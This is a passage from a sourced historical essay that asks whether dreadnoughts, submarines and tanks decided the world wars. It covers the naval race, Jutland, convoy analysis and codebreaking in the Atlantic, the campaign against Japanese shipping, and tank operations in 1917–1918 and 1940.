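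The plan assumed that Britain could not keep pace. The memorandum argued that the British navy was so large that it would have to spend its money replacing old ships, and that it already had trouble finding sailors. As Seligmann explains the calculation, a German fleet of 60 battleships would require at least 90 British ones, which Tirpitz thought Britain could neither afford nor man. In practice, Germany ran short of money. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, describes how Britain raised new taxes while German governments struggled to do so and critics called for money to go back to the army. Bönker considers the race decided almost as soon as it started. Britain entered the war with 45 dreadnoughts and Germany with 26, counting ships under construction.

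Tirpitz had also counted on Britain having to keep ships elsewhere. But the German build-up helped push Britain towards an alliance with Japan in 1902 and an agreement with France in 1904, which reduced that need. After Japan destroyed most of the Russian fleet in 1905, Fisher could bring ships home. History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War* puts the number of British battleships in home waters at 16 at the start of 1904 and 25 by the end of 1905.

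Tirpitz's theory might have failed even with a stronger German fleet, because it required the British to come to the German coast. He expected them to blockade the ports at close range, where German ships could wear them down with mines and torpedoes before a battle. But Britain lies across the exits from the North Sea, so it could close the Channel in the south and the gap between Scotland and Norway in the north while keeping its battleships hundreds of miles from the German bases.

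### Jutland

The two fleets met in strength only once, off the coast of Denmark on 31 May and 1 June 1916. Britain had 37 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers there and Germany 21. (*Dreadnought* was in refit and missed the battle. Its one success of the war was to ram and sink a submarine in 1915.)

Reinhard Scheer, the German commander, hoped to trap part of the British fleet. The scouting forces fought first, and the Germans soon sank two British battlecruisers. The remaining British ships then turned north and drew Scheer towards the main fleet under John Jellicoe. Scheer was outnumbered and turned away while his torpedo boats attacked to cover him. Jellicoe turned his battleships away from the torpedoes, and the fleets lost contact as the light faded. Jellicoe avoided a night battle, for which his fleet was poorly prepared, and signalling errors helped Scheer get home.

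| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Men killed | about 6,100 | 2,551 |
| Dreadnought battleships lost | 0 | 0 |
| Battlecruisers lost | 3 | 1 |
| Older battleships lost | 0 | 1 |
| Cruisers lost | 3 | 4 |
| Destroyers and torpedo boats lost | 8 | 5 |

The Germans claimed a victory at Jutland, and 1914-1918-online agrees on losses alone. The Western Front Association's *British Casualties at the Battle of Jutland* (2008) calls the battle tactically indecisive but a strategic success for Britain, because the German fleet then stayed in port. The fleet did come out again a few times, but it never fought another full battle.

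The two zeros in the table show that none of the 44 dreadnought battleships at Jutland sank. Ross blames the loss of the battlecruisers partly on doctrine. Fisher had meant them to hunt raiders across the oceans, but the Admiralty attached them to the battle fleet, where their thin armour was a serious weakness.

Neither commander had much reason to fight to the end. Scheer would probably have lost. Jellicoe already controlled the exits from the North Sea, so Britain had less to gain from a victory than to lose from a defeat. Pursuit was dangerous because a retreating fleet could lay mines and fire torpedoes in the path of its pursuers. In October 1914 a single mine off Ireland had sunk *Audacious*, a battleship only a year old. A fleet that wanted to avoid a decisive battle could therefore usually do so.

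### The blockade

The best argument that the battleships were decisive is that they made the blockade of Germany possible. The ships that stopped merchant vessels north of Scotland were mostly converted liners with a few guns, and a German squadron could have sunk them easily. They were safe because Jellicoe's fleet was anchored in Orkney, ready to intercept an attack. The same fleet protected the army's route to France and Britain's imports, which in 1900 had supplied 58% of the calories the British ate.

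The blockade worked slowly because Germany could still trade with neutral neighbours, and Britain did not tightly restrict that trade until about 1916. Shortages of food, fertiliser and raw materials then became severe. Estimates of the resulting German civilian deaths range from about 424,000 to the 763,000 that German authorities claimed in 1918. Historians disagree about how much of the hunger was due to the blockade and how much to bad food policy and the loss of farm workers and horses to the army. Germany fought on for more than four years and asked for an armistice only when its armies were losing in France.

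Still, the fleet comes fairly close to passing the test for a decisive technology. With no dreadnoughts against Germany's 17, Britain might well have lost control of the North Sea and then the war. But such a one-sided gap was never likely between peers. If nobody had built dreadnoughts, Britain would probably have started the war with a comfortable lead in older battleships. It would still have lain across Germany's routes to the open sea, and could have imposed much the same blockade. After Jutland, Scheer concluded that even a successful battle would not force Britain to make peace, and he urged the Kaiser to use submarines against British merchant shipping.

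## Submarine war on merchant shipping in both world wars

Germany began the submarine campaign Scheer wanted in February 1917. The German navy had calculated that Britain would have to ask for peace within five months if German submarines, or U-boats, sank merchant ships without restriction, including neutral ones. Holtzendorff (1916), the head of the Admiralty Staff, gave the figures in a memorandum of 22 December to Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg.

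### The German calculation

Britain had about 20 million gross tons of merchant shipping. (A gross ton measures a ship's enclosed volume, not its weight.) Holtzendorff subtracted the ships that were serving the armed forces, helping allies or under repair, added foreign ships trading with Britain, and arrived at 10.75 million tons that kept the country supplied. He expected U-boats to sink 600,000 tons a month, and fear to keep away two-fifths of the 3 million neutral tons. After five months, Britain's trade would therefore have fallen by

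(5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 3) ÷ 10.75 = 4.2 ÷ 10.75 ≈ 39%.

The sinking rate was largely an extrapolation. An earlier German estimate of 631,640 tons a month, which Scheer reproduces in his memoir and War Times Journal reprints, was the sum of recent results around Britain, in the Mediterranean and from mines. Holtzendorff thought Britain could survive a restricted campaign, which he expected to sink only 400,000 tons a month and cut trade by 18%. He wanted to start the unrestricted campaign by 1 February, because the 1916 harvest had been poor and Britain would need another 720,000 tons of shipping to fetch grain from as far away as Australia.

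He accepted that the campaign would probably bring the United States into the war, but he thought American entry would have a "practically negligible" effect on shipping and that there were too few ships to carry many American troops across the Atlantic. Germany's leaders agreed to the plan on 9 January. The United States declared war on 6 April.

U-boats sank more shipping than Holtzendorff had promised, but Britain did not ask for peace. Although counts differ slightly, the U-boats sank a little over 500,000 tons in February, between 550,000 and 600,000 in March, about 850,000 to 880,000 in April, and between 600,000 and 700,000 in each of May and June, an average of about 650,000 tons a month.

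His mistake was to assume that the British would hardly react. He subtracted every ton sunk from the 10.75 million supplying Britain, as if the government could not move ships from other routes, build more, or use the remaining ones for the most essential cargoes. It did all three, had pasture ploughed up to grow grain, and later rationed food. Most neutral ships came back after the first shock. The British also began to protect their ships better, and monthly sinkings fell below 600,000 tons in July and stayed below that level. If the German advantage began in February, it lasted about half a year. By the armistice, about two million American soldiers had reached France. Havern (2020), in *Ensuring the Lifeline to Victory*, blames the "flawed calculus" of January 1917 for a chain of events that ended in German defeat and revolution.

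### Why convoy worked

The most important countermeasure was the convoy, a centuries-old practice in which merchant ships sail as a group with warships to escort them. The Admiralty resisted convoys until the spring of 1917, partly because a group looked like a bigger target and partly because ships would waste time waiting for each other. After that, U-boats sank fewer than one in a hundred of the ships that crossed the ocean in convoy, and several times that share of ships sailing alone.

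The US Navy's analysts later worked out why, and *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (1946), gives their explanation in three steps.

A U-boat first has to find something. A hundred ships sailing alone give it a hundred chances, and two convoys of fifty give it two. A convoy is visible from further away, mainly because at least one ship is usually making smoke, but the range at which a U-boat detects it grows only roughly with the cube root of the number of ships. With *n* ships in each convoy, U-boats therefore make

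*n*^(1/3) ÷ *n* = *n*^(−2/3)

times as many contacts as they would if the same ships sailed alone. For 30 ships this is about one-tenth. Next, the U-boat has to reach a firing position, and the analysts estimated that escorts halved its chance of doing so. Finally, it has to hit something, which is about twice as easy with a convoy because a torpedo that misses one ship may hit another. Multiplying the three gives 1/10 × 1/2 × 2, so a ship in convoy should run about a tenth of the risk.

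In this estimate, the protection from escorts offsets the fact that a convoy is an easier target, and nearly all the benefit comes from leaving most of the ocean empty of ships. The actual difference in losses was smaller than estimated. In American waters in early 1942, losses were 4% a month in convoy and 20% outside it. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* attributes the discrepancy with the estimate to U-boats calling each other to the scene, since an average of two U-boats at each contact would explain it.

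The Admiralty had been right that convoys waste shipping capacity. In a sample of American coastal traffic from June 1943, convoyed ships carried only 69% of what they could have carried alone, because they waited in port and then moved at the speed of the slowest ship. At the loss rates above, ships sailing alone would still have delivered more cargo in total for the first six or seven months, so convoys were the better choice only if the war lasted longer than that.

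### Blackett and the size of convoys

Early in the Second World War the Admiralty thought large convoys were dangerous. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who directed the Royal Navy's operational research (the scientific study of how forces perform in practice), showed that they were safer than small ones. Military History Now's *Slide Rule Strategy* (2023) calls this perhaps his most famous wartime report. According to the Naval Submarine League, Blackett set out to measure the value of escorts, noticed in the statistics that convoy size mattered, and tested the conclusion by imagining his own children crossing the Atlantic. Another analyst later gave the geometrical explanation.

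Suppose that *n* evenly spaced ships fill a circle of radius *r*. The area is proportional to *n*, so *r* is proportional to √*n*. The escorts patrol a ring at a distance *d* outside the convoy, and its length is 2π(*r* + *d*). Doubling the number of ships multiplies *r* by 1.41 but does not change *d*. If *d* initially equals *r*, the ring grows by only about a fifth. The same escorts can therefore guard twice as many ships with slightly larger gaps between escorts.

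A U-boat that got through these gaps could not do much more damage to a large convoy than to a small one. It had few torpedoes ready to fire, and a torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards could cross only three or four columns of ships. If the number of ships sunk stays about the same, the share sunk is inversely proportional to the number of ships in the convoy. The American analysts found this pattern in 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. The last column of the table below divides the sinkings by the midpoint of each size range.

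| Merchant ships in convoy | Average escorts | Ships sunk per convoy | Approximate share sunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.6% |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

Larger convoys also sail less often, so each can have more escorts and aircraft. Allowing for this, the analysts estimated that a ship in a 90-ship convoy ran about a tenth of the risk of one in a 30-ship convoy. They had partly guessed the curves behind this estimate, so the finding that larger convoys were safer is more reliable than the exact figure. The result also depended on German tactics. Naval researchers feared that U-boats might start firing salvoes into convoys from outside the escort screen, which would have made a large, dense convoy a better target, but the Germans did not adopt this method in time.

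The Royal Navy could have had some of this analysis much sooner. *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, in The Naval Review, describes finding in the Admiralty's vaults a mathematical study of convoy defence by a reserve officer named Appleyard, an electrical engineer in civilian life. The navy had printed the study early in 1918 and ignored it.

### The Atlantic from 1940 to May 1943

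Britain started convoys within days of the outbreak of war in 1939. U-boats at first attacked from underwater by day, and escorts could find them with asdic. This was the British name for sonar, which detects a submerged object by the echo of a sound pulse. After the fall of France in June 1940 gave the U-boats bases on the Bay of Biscay, they began to attack on the surface at night, where asdic was of little use against them. They were also faster on the surface. A U-boat could make about 17 knots there but only about 7 underwater, and it could not keep up that underwater speed for long.

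Britain lost many ships to German submarines, but in March 1941 escorts sank the boats of the three most successful U-boat captains. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, then relied increasingly on wolf packs. Up to 25 boats waited about 20 miles apart in a line across the convoy routes. The first to sight a convoy followed it and reported by radio, headquarters directed the others to it, and they attacked together at night. This could overwhelm the escorts, but it required U-boats to travel on the surface and use their radios often.

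In early 1942 many U-boats moved to the American coast, where ships still sailed alone. The Americans gradually introduced convoys, and by autumn the packs had returned to the middle of the Atlantic. Aircraft from Canada, Iceland and Britain could not reach this area, which became known as the air gap. *Summary of Antisubmarine Warfare World War II*, another chapter of the American study, gives these monthly averages for all oceans, with tonnage in thousands of gross tons. The U-boat figures include Italian and Japanese submarines.

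| Period | Sunk by U-boats | Lost from all causes | Newly built | U-boats sunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 1939 – June 1940 | 106 | 281 | 57 | 3.2 |
| July 1940 – Mar 1941 | 224 | 456 | 114 | 3.1 |
| Apr – Dec 1941 | 175 | 362 | 175 | 4.7 |
| Jan – Sept 1942 | 508 | 704 | 515 | 8.4 |
| Oct 1942 – June 1943 | 394 | 491 | 1,026 | 19.9 |
| July 1943 – May 1944 | 105 | 183 | 1,160 | 23.0 |
| June 1944 – Apr 1945 | 57 | 124 | 850 | 24.4 |

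These averages hide the crisis in the fifth period. According to *Large Wolf Packs Battle North Atlantic Convoys*, U-boats sank 116 ships totaling 712,000 tons in November 1942, their best month of the war. Storms cut losses to 35 ships in January 1943, but losses then rose again. The table combines worldwide totals from that source with North Atlantic figures from a once-secret US Navy study by Behrens (1954), *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication*.

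| 1943 | Ships sunk by U-boats, worldwide | Tons | Ships sunk, North Atlantic | U-boats sunk, North Atlantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 63 | 359,000 | 36 | 10 |
| March | 107 | 627,000 | 48 | 6 |
| April | 56 | 328,000 | 20 | 10 |
| May | 50 | 265,000 | 19 | 34 |

In mid-March about 40 U-boats gathered against two convoys, HX 229 and SC 122, and sank 21 ships for the loss of one boat. Stephen Roskill, the official historian of the Royal Navy's war, quotes the Naval Staff's later admission in *The Battle of the Atlantic* that convoy had looked as if it might no longer be "an effective system of defence". The loss rates make this seem too gloomy. In the main North Atlantic convoys, U-boats sank about 3% of ships per crossing that winter and about 5% in March, the worst month. More ships were going down mainly because the Germans were finding more convoys, while the escorts were protecting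 them about as well as before.

The change took two months. At the beginning of May, about 40 U-boats attacked convoy ONS 5 and sank 12 ships, but lost seven of their own. Later that month, four groups of U-boats tried to attack convoy SC 130. They sank nothing and, by Roskill's count, lost five boats. Estimates of U-boat losses for the month range from 41 to 44. Dönitz withdrew from the North Atlantic convoy routes around 22 May. In June, 850 ships crossed in the main convoys, and U-boats sank none of them.

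### Why no single device explains the turn

Air cover has perhaps the strongest claim to have decided the campaign against the U-boats. Aircraft could protect a convoy even without sinking U-boats, because a U-boat that dived could no longer keep up with the convoy or lead others to it. Between August and December 1942, U-boats torpedoed 1.75 ships a day from the convoys they were following when no aircraft were present, and 0.60 when aircraft were. The packs were about the same size in both cases, and the aircraft made only about four visits a day. Blackett estimated that one very long range Liberator, a four-engined American bomber with extra fuel, saved at least half a dozen merchant ships in its service life.

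The Liberator was no longer new in 1943, and the Allies had plenty of them, but in February Britain's Coastal Command had only one squadron of the very long range version. By July it had 37 of these aircraft, while the US Navy had received 209 Liberators, many of which it used in the Pacific. Between January and May 1943, Allied bombers flew about 3,600 sorties against the U-boat bases in France. They lost 98 aircraft and never got a bomb through the roof of a submarine shelter. Roskill thought that if Britain had lost in the Atlantic, historians would have blamed the lack of two more long-range squadrons.

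However, aircraft did little in the critical hours of the fight for ONS 5. On the night of 5–6 May, in fog, the escorts drove off about 24 attacks and sank four U-boats without losing another merchant ship. The U-boat crews could not see the escorts, but the escorts could detect the surfaced boats with centimetric radar. This radar used a wavelength of about 10 centimetres and was made possible by a British invention of 1940.

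Radar's value rose and fell with German countermeasures. In October 1942 U-boats began to carry a receiver that detected the older radar, which had a wavelength of about 1.5 metres, and warned them to dive. Sightings by aircraft over the Bay of Biscay fell from nine to four per 1,000 hours of patrol. They rose to 11 after centimetric sets, which the receiver could not detect, arrived in February and March 1943. The Germans suspected infrared detectors and other causes, and Dönitz ordered boats to stay on the surface and shoot back at aircraft, which made the boats better targets. Sternhell and Thorndike drew only one general conclusion from the whole campaign, that it was "a continual interplay of measures and countermeasures".

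Direction finding located U-boats by their radio transmissions. Shore stations estimated a boat's position by comparing bearings taken from several places. By late 1942 many escorts also carried a set that gave them the bearing of a nearby U-boat, and they could steer along it and force the boat to dive. The Germans worried about the shore stations but ignored the sets on ships, and during one battle in February 1943 the attacking U-boats made 108 transmissions in 72 hours.

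Escort carriers, small aircraft carriers that sailed with the convoys, closed the air gap wherever they went, but only a few had arrived by May. Of the 60 U-boats Behrens counts as sunk in the North Atlantic from February to May, carrier aircraft sank three, land-based aircraft 30 and surface ships 27.

*Numbers are Essential* offers a simpler explanation, crediting the defeat of the wolf packs to extra warships, two new long-range squadrons and the carriers. In March the Allies suspended the convoys to northern Russia and moved ships from other duties, which allowed them to form six support groups of warships that could go to any convoy in trouble. More escorts certainly helped. In 1941 and 1942, each U-boat in a pack sank an average of 0.88 ships against one to four escorts, and 0.34 against ten to fifteen. But Max Horton, the admiral in charge of the convoys' defence, thought training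 mattered more than numbers. Convoy SC 118 had 12 warships at the height of its battle in February, twice the usual number, and still lost 13 merchant ships. The reinforcements had never trained with the group they joined.

### Codebreaking on both sides

The Germans could read much of the Allies' convoy cipher in early 1943. Behrens found from the U-boat command's captured war diary that the command had used decrypted signals against 27% of the North Atlantic convoys between January and May. U-boats found convoys about twice as often when the command had such information. Behrens estimated that the Allies lost more than 60 ships because of the decrypted signals between July 1942 and March 1944, out of 263 sunk from the convoys studied.

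The Allies changed the cipher in June 1943, just after the U-boats had withdrawn. When the packs came back in September, they had little useful decrypted intelligence. Per boat, they found convoys about a fifth less often than in the spring, but they sank about five-sixths fewer ships. The loss of intelligence was therefore probably a minor part of their failure, and what happened after they found a convoy mattered more. (Behrens warns against reading the figures too exactly.)

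Allied codebreakers regained access to the U-boats' Enigma cipher in December 1942, after most of a year without it. The Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase* (1953) describes how the Allies used the decrypted signals to locate the packs, route convoys around them, check direction-finding results and direct hunting groups. It is hard to estimate how many ships this saved. Routing convoys around the packs also became harder as the number of U-boats at sea grew, staying above 100 for most of the winter.

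Because codebreaking was kept secret, wartime analyses and Roskill's official history give radar, aircraft and escorts some credit that belongs to codebreakers. The analysts did not know which reports came from decrypts, and Roskill's history appeared in 1956, long before Britain let anyone write about the decrypts. The U-boat command made a similar mistake in early 1943, when it investigated how the Allies were finding its boats, decided that its ciphers were secure, and blamed radar.

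### The share owed to shipbuilding

Dönitz, like Holtzendorff, hoped to sink ships faster than the enemy could replace them. He was succeeding between January and September 1942, when the Allied and neutral merchant fleet shrank by an average of 189,000 tons a month. Over the next nine months it grew by 535,000 tons a month. Increased construction accounted for 511,000 tons of that 724,000-ton monthly improvement, or about 70%, and lower losses for the other 213,000. From July 1943 to May 1944, construction's share of the improvement was about 55%, because U-boats were sinking so little.

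Even in March 1943, the Allies lost about 693,000 tons of shipping to the enemy while building over a million tons a month on average, so it is very unlikely that a few more months like March would have lost them the war. Such losses might still have delayed the invasion of France, because new ships in the Pacific could not carry tanks to England and trained crews were harder to replace than ships. But the campaign to sink ships faster than the Allies could build them had failed before the escorts' victory in May.

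U-boats did not decide either war, although they were probably a good investment. In the Second World War, Axis submarines sank 2,753 ships totaling 14.6 million tons, about three for every submarine lost, and tied up a huge number of Allied ships and aircraft. Germany responded to the defeat of 1943 with the Type XXI, a submarine that was fast underwater, but only two began war patrols before the surrender, and neither sank a ship.

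### The American campaign against Japan

American submarines had similar limits to the German ones but did far better. *Summaries of Japanese Shipping Losses* credits them with sinking 1,113 merchant ships totaling 4.78 million tons, or 55% of the merchant tonnage Japan lost. They did this even though their torpedoes often ran too deep or failed to explode until the navy fixed them in late 1943. The United States lost 52 submarines in the war, while Germany lost more than 700.

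Japan depended on imports as much as Britain did, but it had prepared very little to protect them. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The War Against Japanese Transportation 1941-1945* (1947) describes merchant ships with dummy wooden guns and groups of ships sailing without escort. The army, the navy and civilian ministries each ran a separate fleet, so empty ships passed each other in opposite directions during a severe shortage. According to a book extract on the blog Far Outliers (2022), Japan had no convoy system until late 1943 and did not use convoys routinely until spring 1944.

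Even then the convoys were small. In a set of American attacks that Sternhell and Thorndike analyse, more than half of the targets were single ships. Submarines sank 23% of those, but only about 11% of the ships in groups of four, so Blackett's rule held in the Pacific too. Japan never had enough escorts to take advantage of it, and those it had lacked good equipment for finding submarines. The National Institute for Defense Studies, a Japanese government institute, describes how a pack of American submarines attacked convoy HI-72, which was heading north from Singapore in September 1944 with nine transports and five escorts. The first ship to sink was an escort.

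Japan could not build ships fast enough to replace its losses either, and its available shipping was already falling in April 1942. American submarines sank 3 million tons between September 1943 and the end of 1944. Imports of 16 important materials fell from 20 million tons in 1941 to 10 million in 1944, and to 2.7 million in the first half of 1945. At the surrender, Japan had 650,000 tons of usable steel ships in its home waters, 12% of the fleet it had started with.

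Aircraft did some of this damage, sinking more than a quarter of the tonnage by the figures in *Summaries of Japanese Shipping Losses*. In the last months, mines dropped by bombers closed the ports that submarines could not easily reach. The Survey also doubted that better convoys would have saved the ships from air attack. Japan was very unlikely to win the war even without the American submarine campaign, because the United States could build so much more, so the campaign probably shortened the war without deciding it. But it did to Japan roughly what Holtzendorff had promised to do to Britain, though it took about three and a half years instead of five months.

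## Tanks in 1918 and 1940

Britain developed the tank to get past the machine guns, artillery and barbed wire that stopped most attacks on the Western Front. It was an armoured, tracked vehicle that could flatten wire, cross trenches and keep out ordinary bullets. The British first used it on the Somme in September 1916, when about a third of their 49 tanks broke down or got stuck before reaching the starting line. The German army broke through the trenches in 1918 with hardly any tanks. In May 1940 German armoured divisions reached the Channel ten days after crossing the border, and the tank gained a reputation for winning campaigns by itself, even though the Allies had more tanks than Germany.

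### What early tanks could do

The Mark IV, the standard British tank of 1917, weighed 28 tons, and its 105-horsepower engine moved it at about walking pace. The "male" version carried two 6-pounder guns and four machine guns, and the "female" had only machine guns. Steering could take four men. The driver signalled two gearsmen at the back to change the gears for each track, while the commander worked the brakes.

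One man could drive the Mark V, which arrived in 1918, but its poor ventilation drew exhaust fumes into the hull. Blaber (2015), in *Tanks in the 'Hundred Days' 1918*, reports that a crew could generally last eight hours and then needed 48 hours of rest. The tanks also wore out quickly. Hugh Elles, who commanded the Tank Corps in France, expected a Mark V to run for about 200 miles before parts of its track drive failed, and some of those miles went on the journey from the railway to the front. Many new tanks came without spare parts. One general blamed Churchill, by then Minister of Munitions, for prioritizing finished tanks over spare parts.

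### Cambrai and Amiens

The British made their first large-scale tank attack near Cambrai on 20 November 1917. The usual count is 476 tanks, including 378 fighting tanks. *Total Tank allocation at Cambrai. 20th November 1917* argues from army papers that there were 432: 324 fighting tanks, 54 spares, 36 for dragging away wire and 18 for supplies. The fighting tanks and spares add up to 378, so the two counts differ mainly in the number of support vehicles.

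The attack gained up to five miles in a day, more than the British had won in three months at Ypres. By evening 179 tanks were out of action. According to EBSCO, direct hits disabled 65 of them, little more than a third, while 71 broke down and 43 got stuck in trenches or soft ground.

At Amiens, on 8 August 1918, the British had better tanks but could not keep them running either.

| Cambrai, 1917 | Tanks | Amiens, 1918 | Tanks |
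|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | 378 | 8 August | 430 |
| 21 November | about half still working | 9 August | about 145 |
| 23 November | almost 100 | 10 August | 85 |
| 27 November | 30 | 11 August | 38 |

The last two figures for Cambrai are for single attacks, so a few more tanks may have been working. The record of one company at Amiens, *10 Battalion A Company 8 August 1918*, shows how the numbers fell so fast. Of its 12 tanks, four failed to start, five ditched or broke down, and German fire knocked out one. Most such losses were temporary. According to Blaber, the army sent 582 tanks for salvage between 8 August and 27 September and found only 14 beyond repair, but the repaired tanks came back too late for the battle they had broken down in.

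Artillery deserves much of the credit for both opening days. Gunners had usually fired trial shots before an attack and then shelled the wire for days, so the defenders knew where to send their reserves. At Cambrai, the British instead calculated their aim from maps and surveys. They located German guns partly by sound ranging, which compares when several microphones pick up the sound of a gun firing. Their 1,003 guns could then open fire just as the attack began, and the tanks cleared paths through the wire. Hammond, in *Cambrai 1917*, thinks these artillery methods shocked the Germans more than anything else.

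The British could not exploit the gap. The Australian War Memorial's *Battle of Cambrai* attributes this to mechanical failures, German reserves and the St Quentin Canal, where one bridge collapsed under a tank. On 30 November the Germans counterattacked with a short bombardment and infantry who bypassed strongpoints. Within about a week they had retaken most of the lost ground or captured other ground in its place.

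Amiens was a greater success. The Allies advanced about eight miles on the first day and took between 12,000 and 15,000 prisoners. According to Travers's *August 8-11, 1918*, they had more than 500 tanks available, but also about 2,000 guns against the Germans' 530 and 1,900 aircraft against 369. Travers attributes the first day's success to surprise, the infantry's drive and firepower, the number of tanks, and the silencing of the German guns. The Tank Museum's *The Battle of Amiens* points out that the tanks' role was to support the infantry.

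The Germans then improved their anti-tank defences. They knocked out about 25% of the tanks engaged in August and about 40% in September, although part of the increase was probably due to the British using tanks in smaller groups. The Allies still advanced, often faster than the tanks could follow. Blaber calls the tank a "useful auxiliary" in these offensives and thinks that waiting for more mass tank attacks would have slowed them. He also suspects that the Tank Corps held tanks back for 1919. By 9 November its training schools had 205 tanks and its fighting brigades had 240. The German army retreated for three months in front of so few working tanks that it probably would not have won the war even if there had been none.

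### The German offensives of spring 1918

On 21 March 1918, the Germans attacked the British between Cambrai and Amiens with about 6,600 guns and perhaps ten tanks, some of them captured. They advanced up to 40 miles over the next two weeks. Germany built only about 20 tanks during the war and used 13 in its largest tank action, at Villers-Bretonneux in April.

This first offensive, Operation Michael, opened with a bombardment of about five hours, when some earlier ones had lasted a week or more. Georg Bruchmüller, the artillery officer most associated with the method, aimed to stop the defenders from coordinating or shooting back rather than to destroy every trench. The guns first hit headquarters, telephone exchanges and enemy batteries, using a lot of gas. They then shelled the front positions and finally moved their fire forward just ahead of the infantry. Small groups of storm troops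 with light machine guns, grenades and flamethrowers looked for gaps, went through them, and left the strongpoints to the units behind. Thick fog helped them, as did the British Fifth Army's overcrowded forward positions and the unfinished defences behind them.

The British had a suitable light machine gun, the Lewis gun, but made less use of it in this way. The Western Front Association's *Tanks and Storm Troopers* suggests that the tank may have been part of the reason, because it seemed to offer the best hope of ending the deadlock. This is difficult to prove, but if true, the tank delayed the adoption of a method that worked without it.

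Operation Michael still failed. The German infantry had to cross ground that earlier battles had wrecked, while horses hauled its guns, food and ammunition. The Allies could bring up reserves by rail and lorry faster than the tired Germans could advance on foot. Four more offensives by July also gained ground but did not decide the war, and Germany lost many of its best soldiers in them. The new methods could break a trench line without tanks, but nobody had yet shown that they could turn a breakthrough into victory.

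### The tanks of 1940

The usual tank count for May 1940 comes from the German military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, who lists 2,439 for Germany and about 4,200 for the Allies. The Allied total includes more than 3,200 French tanks on the north-eastern front and some British tanks that were still in England. The main types were roughly as follows.

| Tank | Number | Thickest armour | Main gun |
|---|---|---|---|
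| German Panzer I | 523 | 13 mm | machine guns |
| German Panzer II | 955 | about 15 mm, more on some | 20 mm |
| Czech-built tanks in German service | 334 | 25 mm | 37 mm |
| German Panzer III | 349 | 30 mm | 37 mm |
| German Panzer IV | 278 | 30 mm | short 75 mm |
| French Renault R35 | about 900 | about 40 mm | short 37 mm |
| French Hotchkiss H35 and H39 | about 800 | about 40 mm | 37 mm |
| French Somua S35 | 250–300 | about 45 mm | 47 mm |
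| French Char B1 bis | 200–270 | 60 mm | 47 mm and 75 mm |
| British Matilda I | about 80 | 60 mm | machine gun |
| British Matilda II | about 23 | 78 mm | 40 mm |

Three-fifths of the German tanks were Panzer Is and IIs, which could do little against French armour. On 16 May one French Char B drove through the village of Stonne, south of Sedan, and by the usual account destroyed 13 German tanks. Its crew later counted 140 hits, none of which had pierced the armour. When British Matildas attacked near Arras five days later, the standard German anti-tank gun could not stop them, so the Germans had to use field guns and heavy anti-aircraft guns.

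The French tanks were worse in ways the table does not show. In most of them, one man alone in the turret had to load, aim, fire, look around and command, while the Panzer III and IV had three men for those jobs. About four-fifths of the French tanks had no radio. Nearly every German tank could at least receive orders, and unit commanders could transmit, so a German company could change direction during a fight. The Char B also burned so much fuel that the Germans caught a French armoured division refuelling on 15 May and wrecked most of it.

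Germany also organised its tanks differently from France, putting them all into ten armoured divisions with motorised infantry, engineers and artillery. It sent seven of these divisions through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills in southern Belgium and Luxembourg. France had several armoured divisions too, some formed only months earlier, but it spread well over a thousand tanks among battalions that supported the infantry.

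### Sedan

The seven divisions had to cross the river Meuse, and the most important crossing was at Sedan on 13 May. German aircraft flew about 1,200 bombing sorties against a few miles of riverbank that day. The bombs destroyed few bunkers, but they drove the French gunners into cover and cut their telephone lines. That afternoon, German infantry and engineers paddled across in rubber boats under fire and captured the bunkers one at a time. The engineers finished a bridge around midnight, and the tanks began to cross the next morning.

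By then much of the French 55th Division, made up largely of older reservists, had run away. On the evening of 13 May a rumour spread that German tanks had reached the village of Bulson, behind the French guns, and gunners and infantry fled. No German tanks had yet crossed the river. Fear of tanks contributed to the rout, but infantry with air support opened the way. On 14 May the Royal Air Force sent 71 bombers against the crossings and lost about 40. French tanks and infantry counterattacked too late and piecemeal.

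The armoured divisions then drove west without waiting for the rest of the army. They reached the sea on 20 May and cut off the best Allied troops in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June. In 1918 the Allies had moved their reserves faster than the attackers could walk, but in 1940 the French command issued orders based on positions the Germans had often left hours earlier.

The French commander, Maurice Gamelin, had made the Germans' task easier. He expected the main attack in central Belgium and sent his best mobile forces there. He also sent the Seventh Army, which could have served as his reserve, as far as the southern Netherlands. When Churchill, now prime minister, flew to Paris on 16 May and asked where the strategic reserve was, Gamelin replied that there was none.

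Germany was lucky as well. Its original plan put the main effort in Belgium, roughly where Gamelin expected it. In January a German officer carrying part of the plan crash-landed in Belgium. The crash, bad weather and objections from General Erich von Manstein gave Hitler time and reason to change the plan. The German columns in the Ardennes got into enormous traffic jams, which Allied pilots reported but hardly attacked. Several senior German officers thought the new plan reckless. Frieser argues that the army had no finished theory of lightning war in 1940 and worked one out afterwards from its success. If Gamelin had kept the Seventh Army near Reims, the campaign might well have been much longer, even with the same German tanks and methods.

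### Biddle's modern system

The American political scientist Stephen Biddle built a general theory on such cases in *Military Power* (2004). The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) explains that Biddle sorted earlier explanations of victory into three groups: larger numbers, better technology, and force employment (how armies use what they have). He thought nobody had proved any of them, and that predictions based on force employment had a poor record too. His own theory gives most weight to force employment but tries to define it precisely enough to test.

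Biddle argues that by 1914 firepower had become so deadly that large bodies of men could not cross open ground and survive, and that later weapons have mainly extended the distance at which this is true. An army that wants to take ground therefore has to expose less of itself. Biddle calls the techniques for doing this the modern system. Soldiers use cover and concealment, spread out, and move in small units that can choose their own route. Other troops suppress the defenders, firing to keep their heads down so they cannot aim. The army also uses combined arms, meaning that infantry, armour, artillery and aircraft protect one another.

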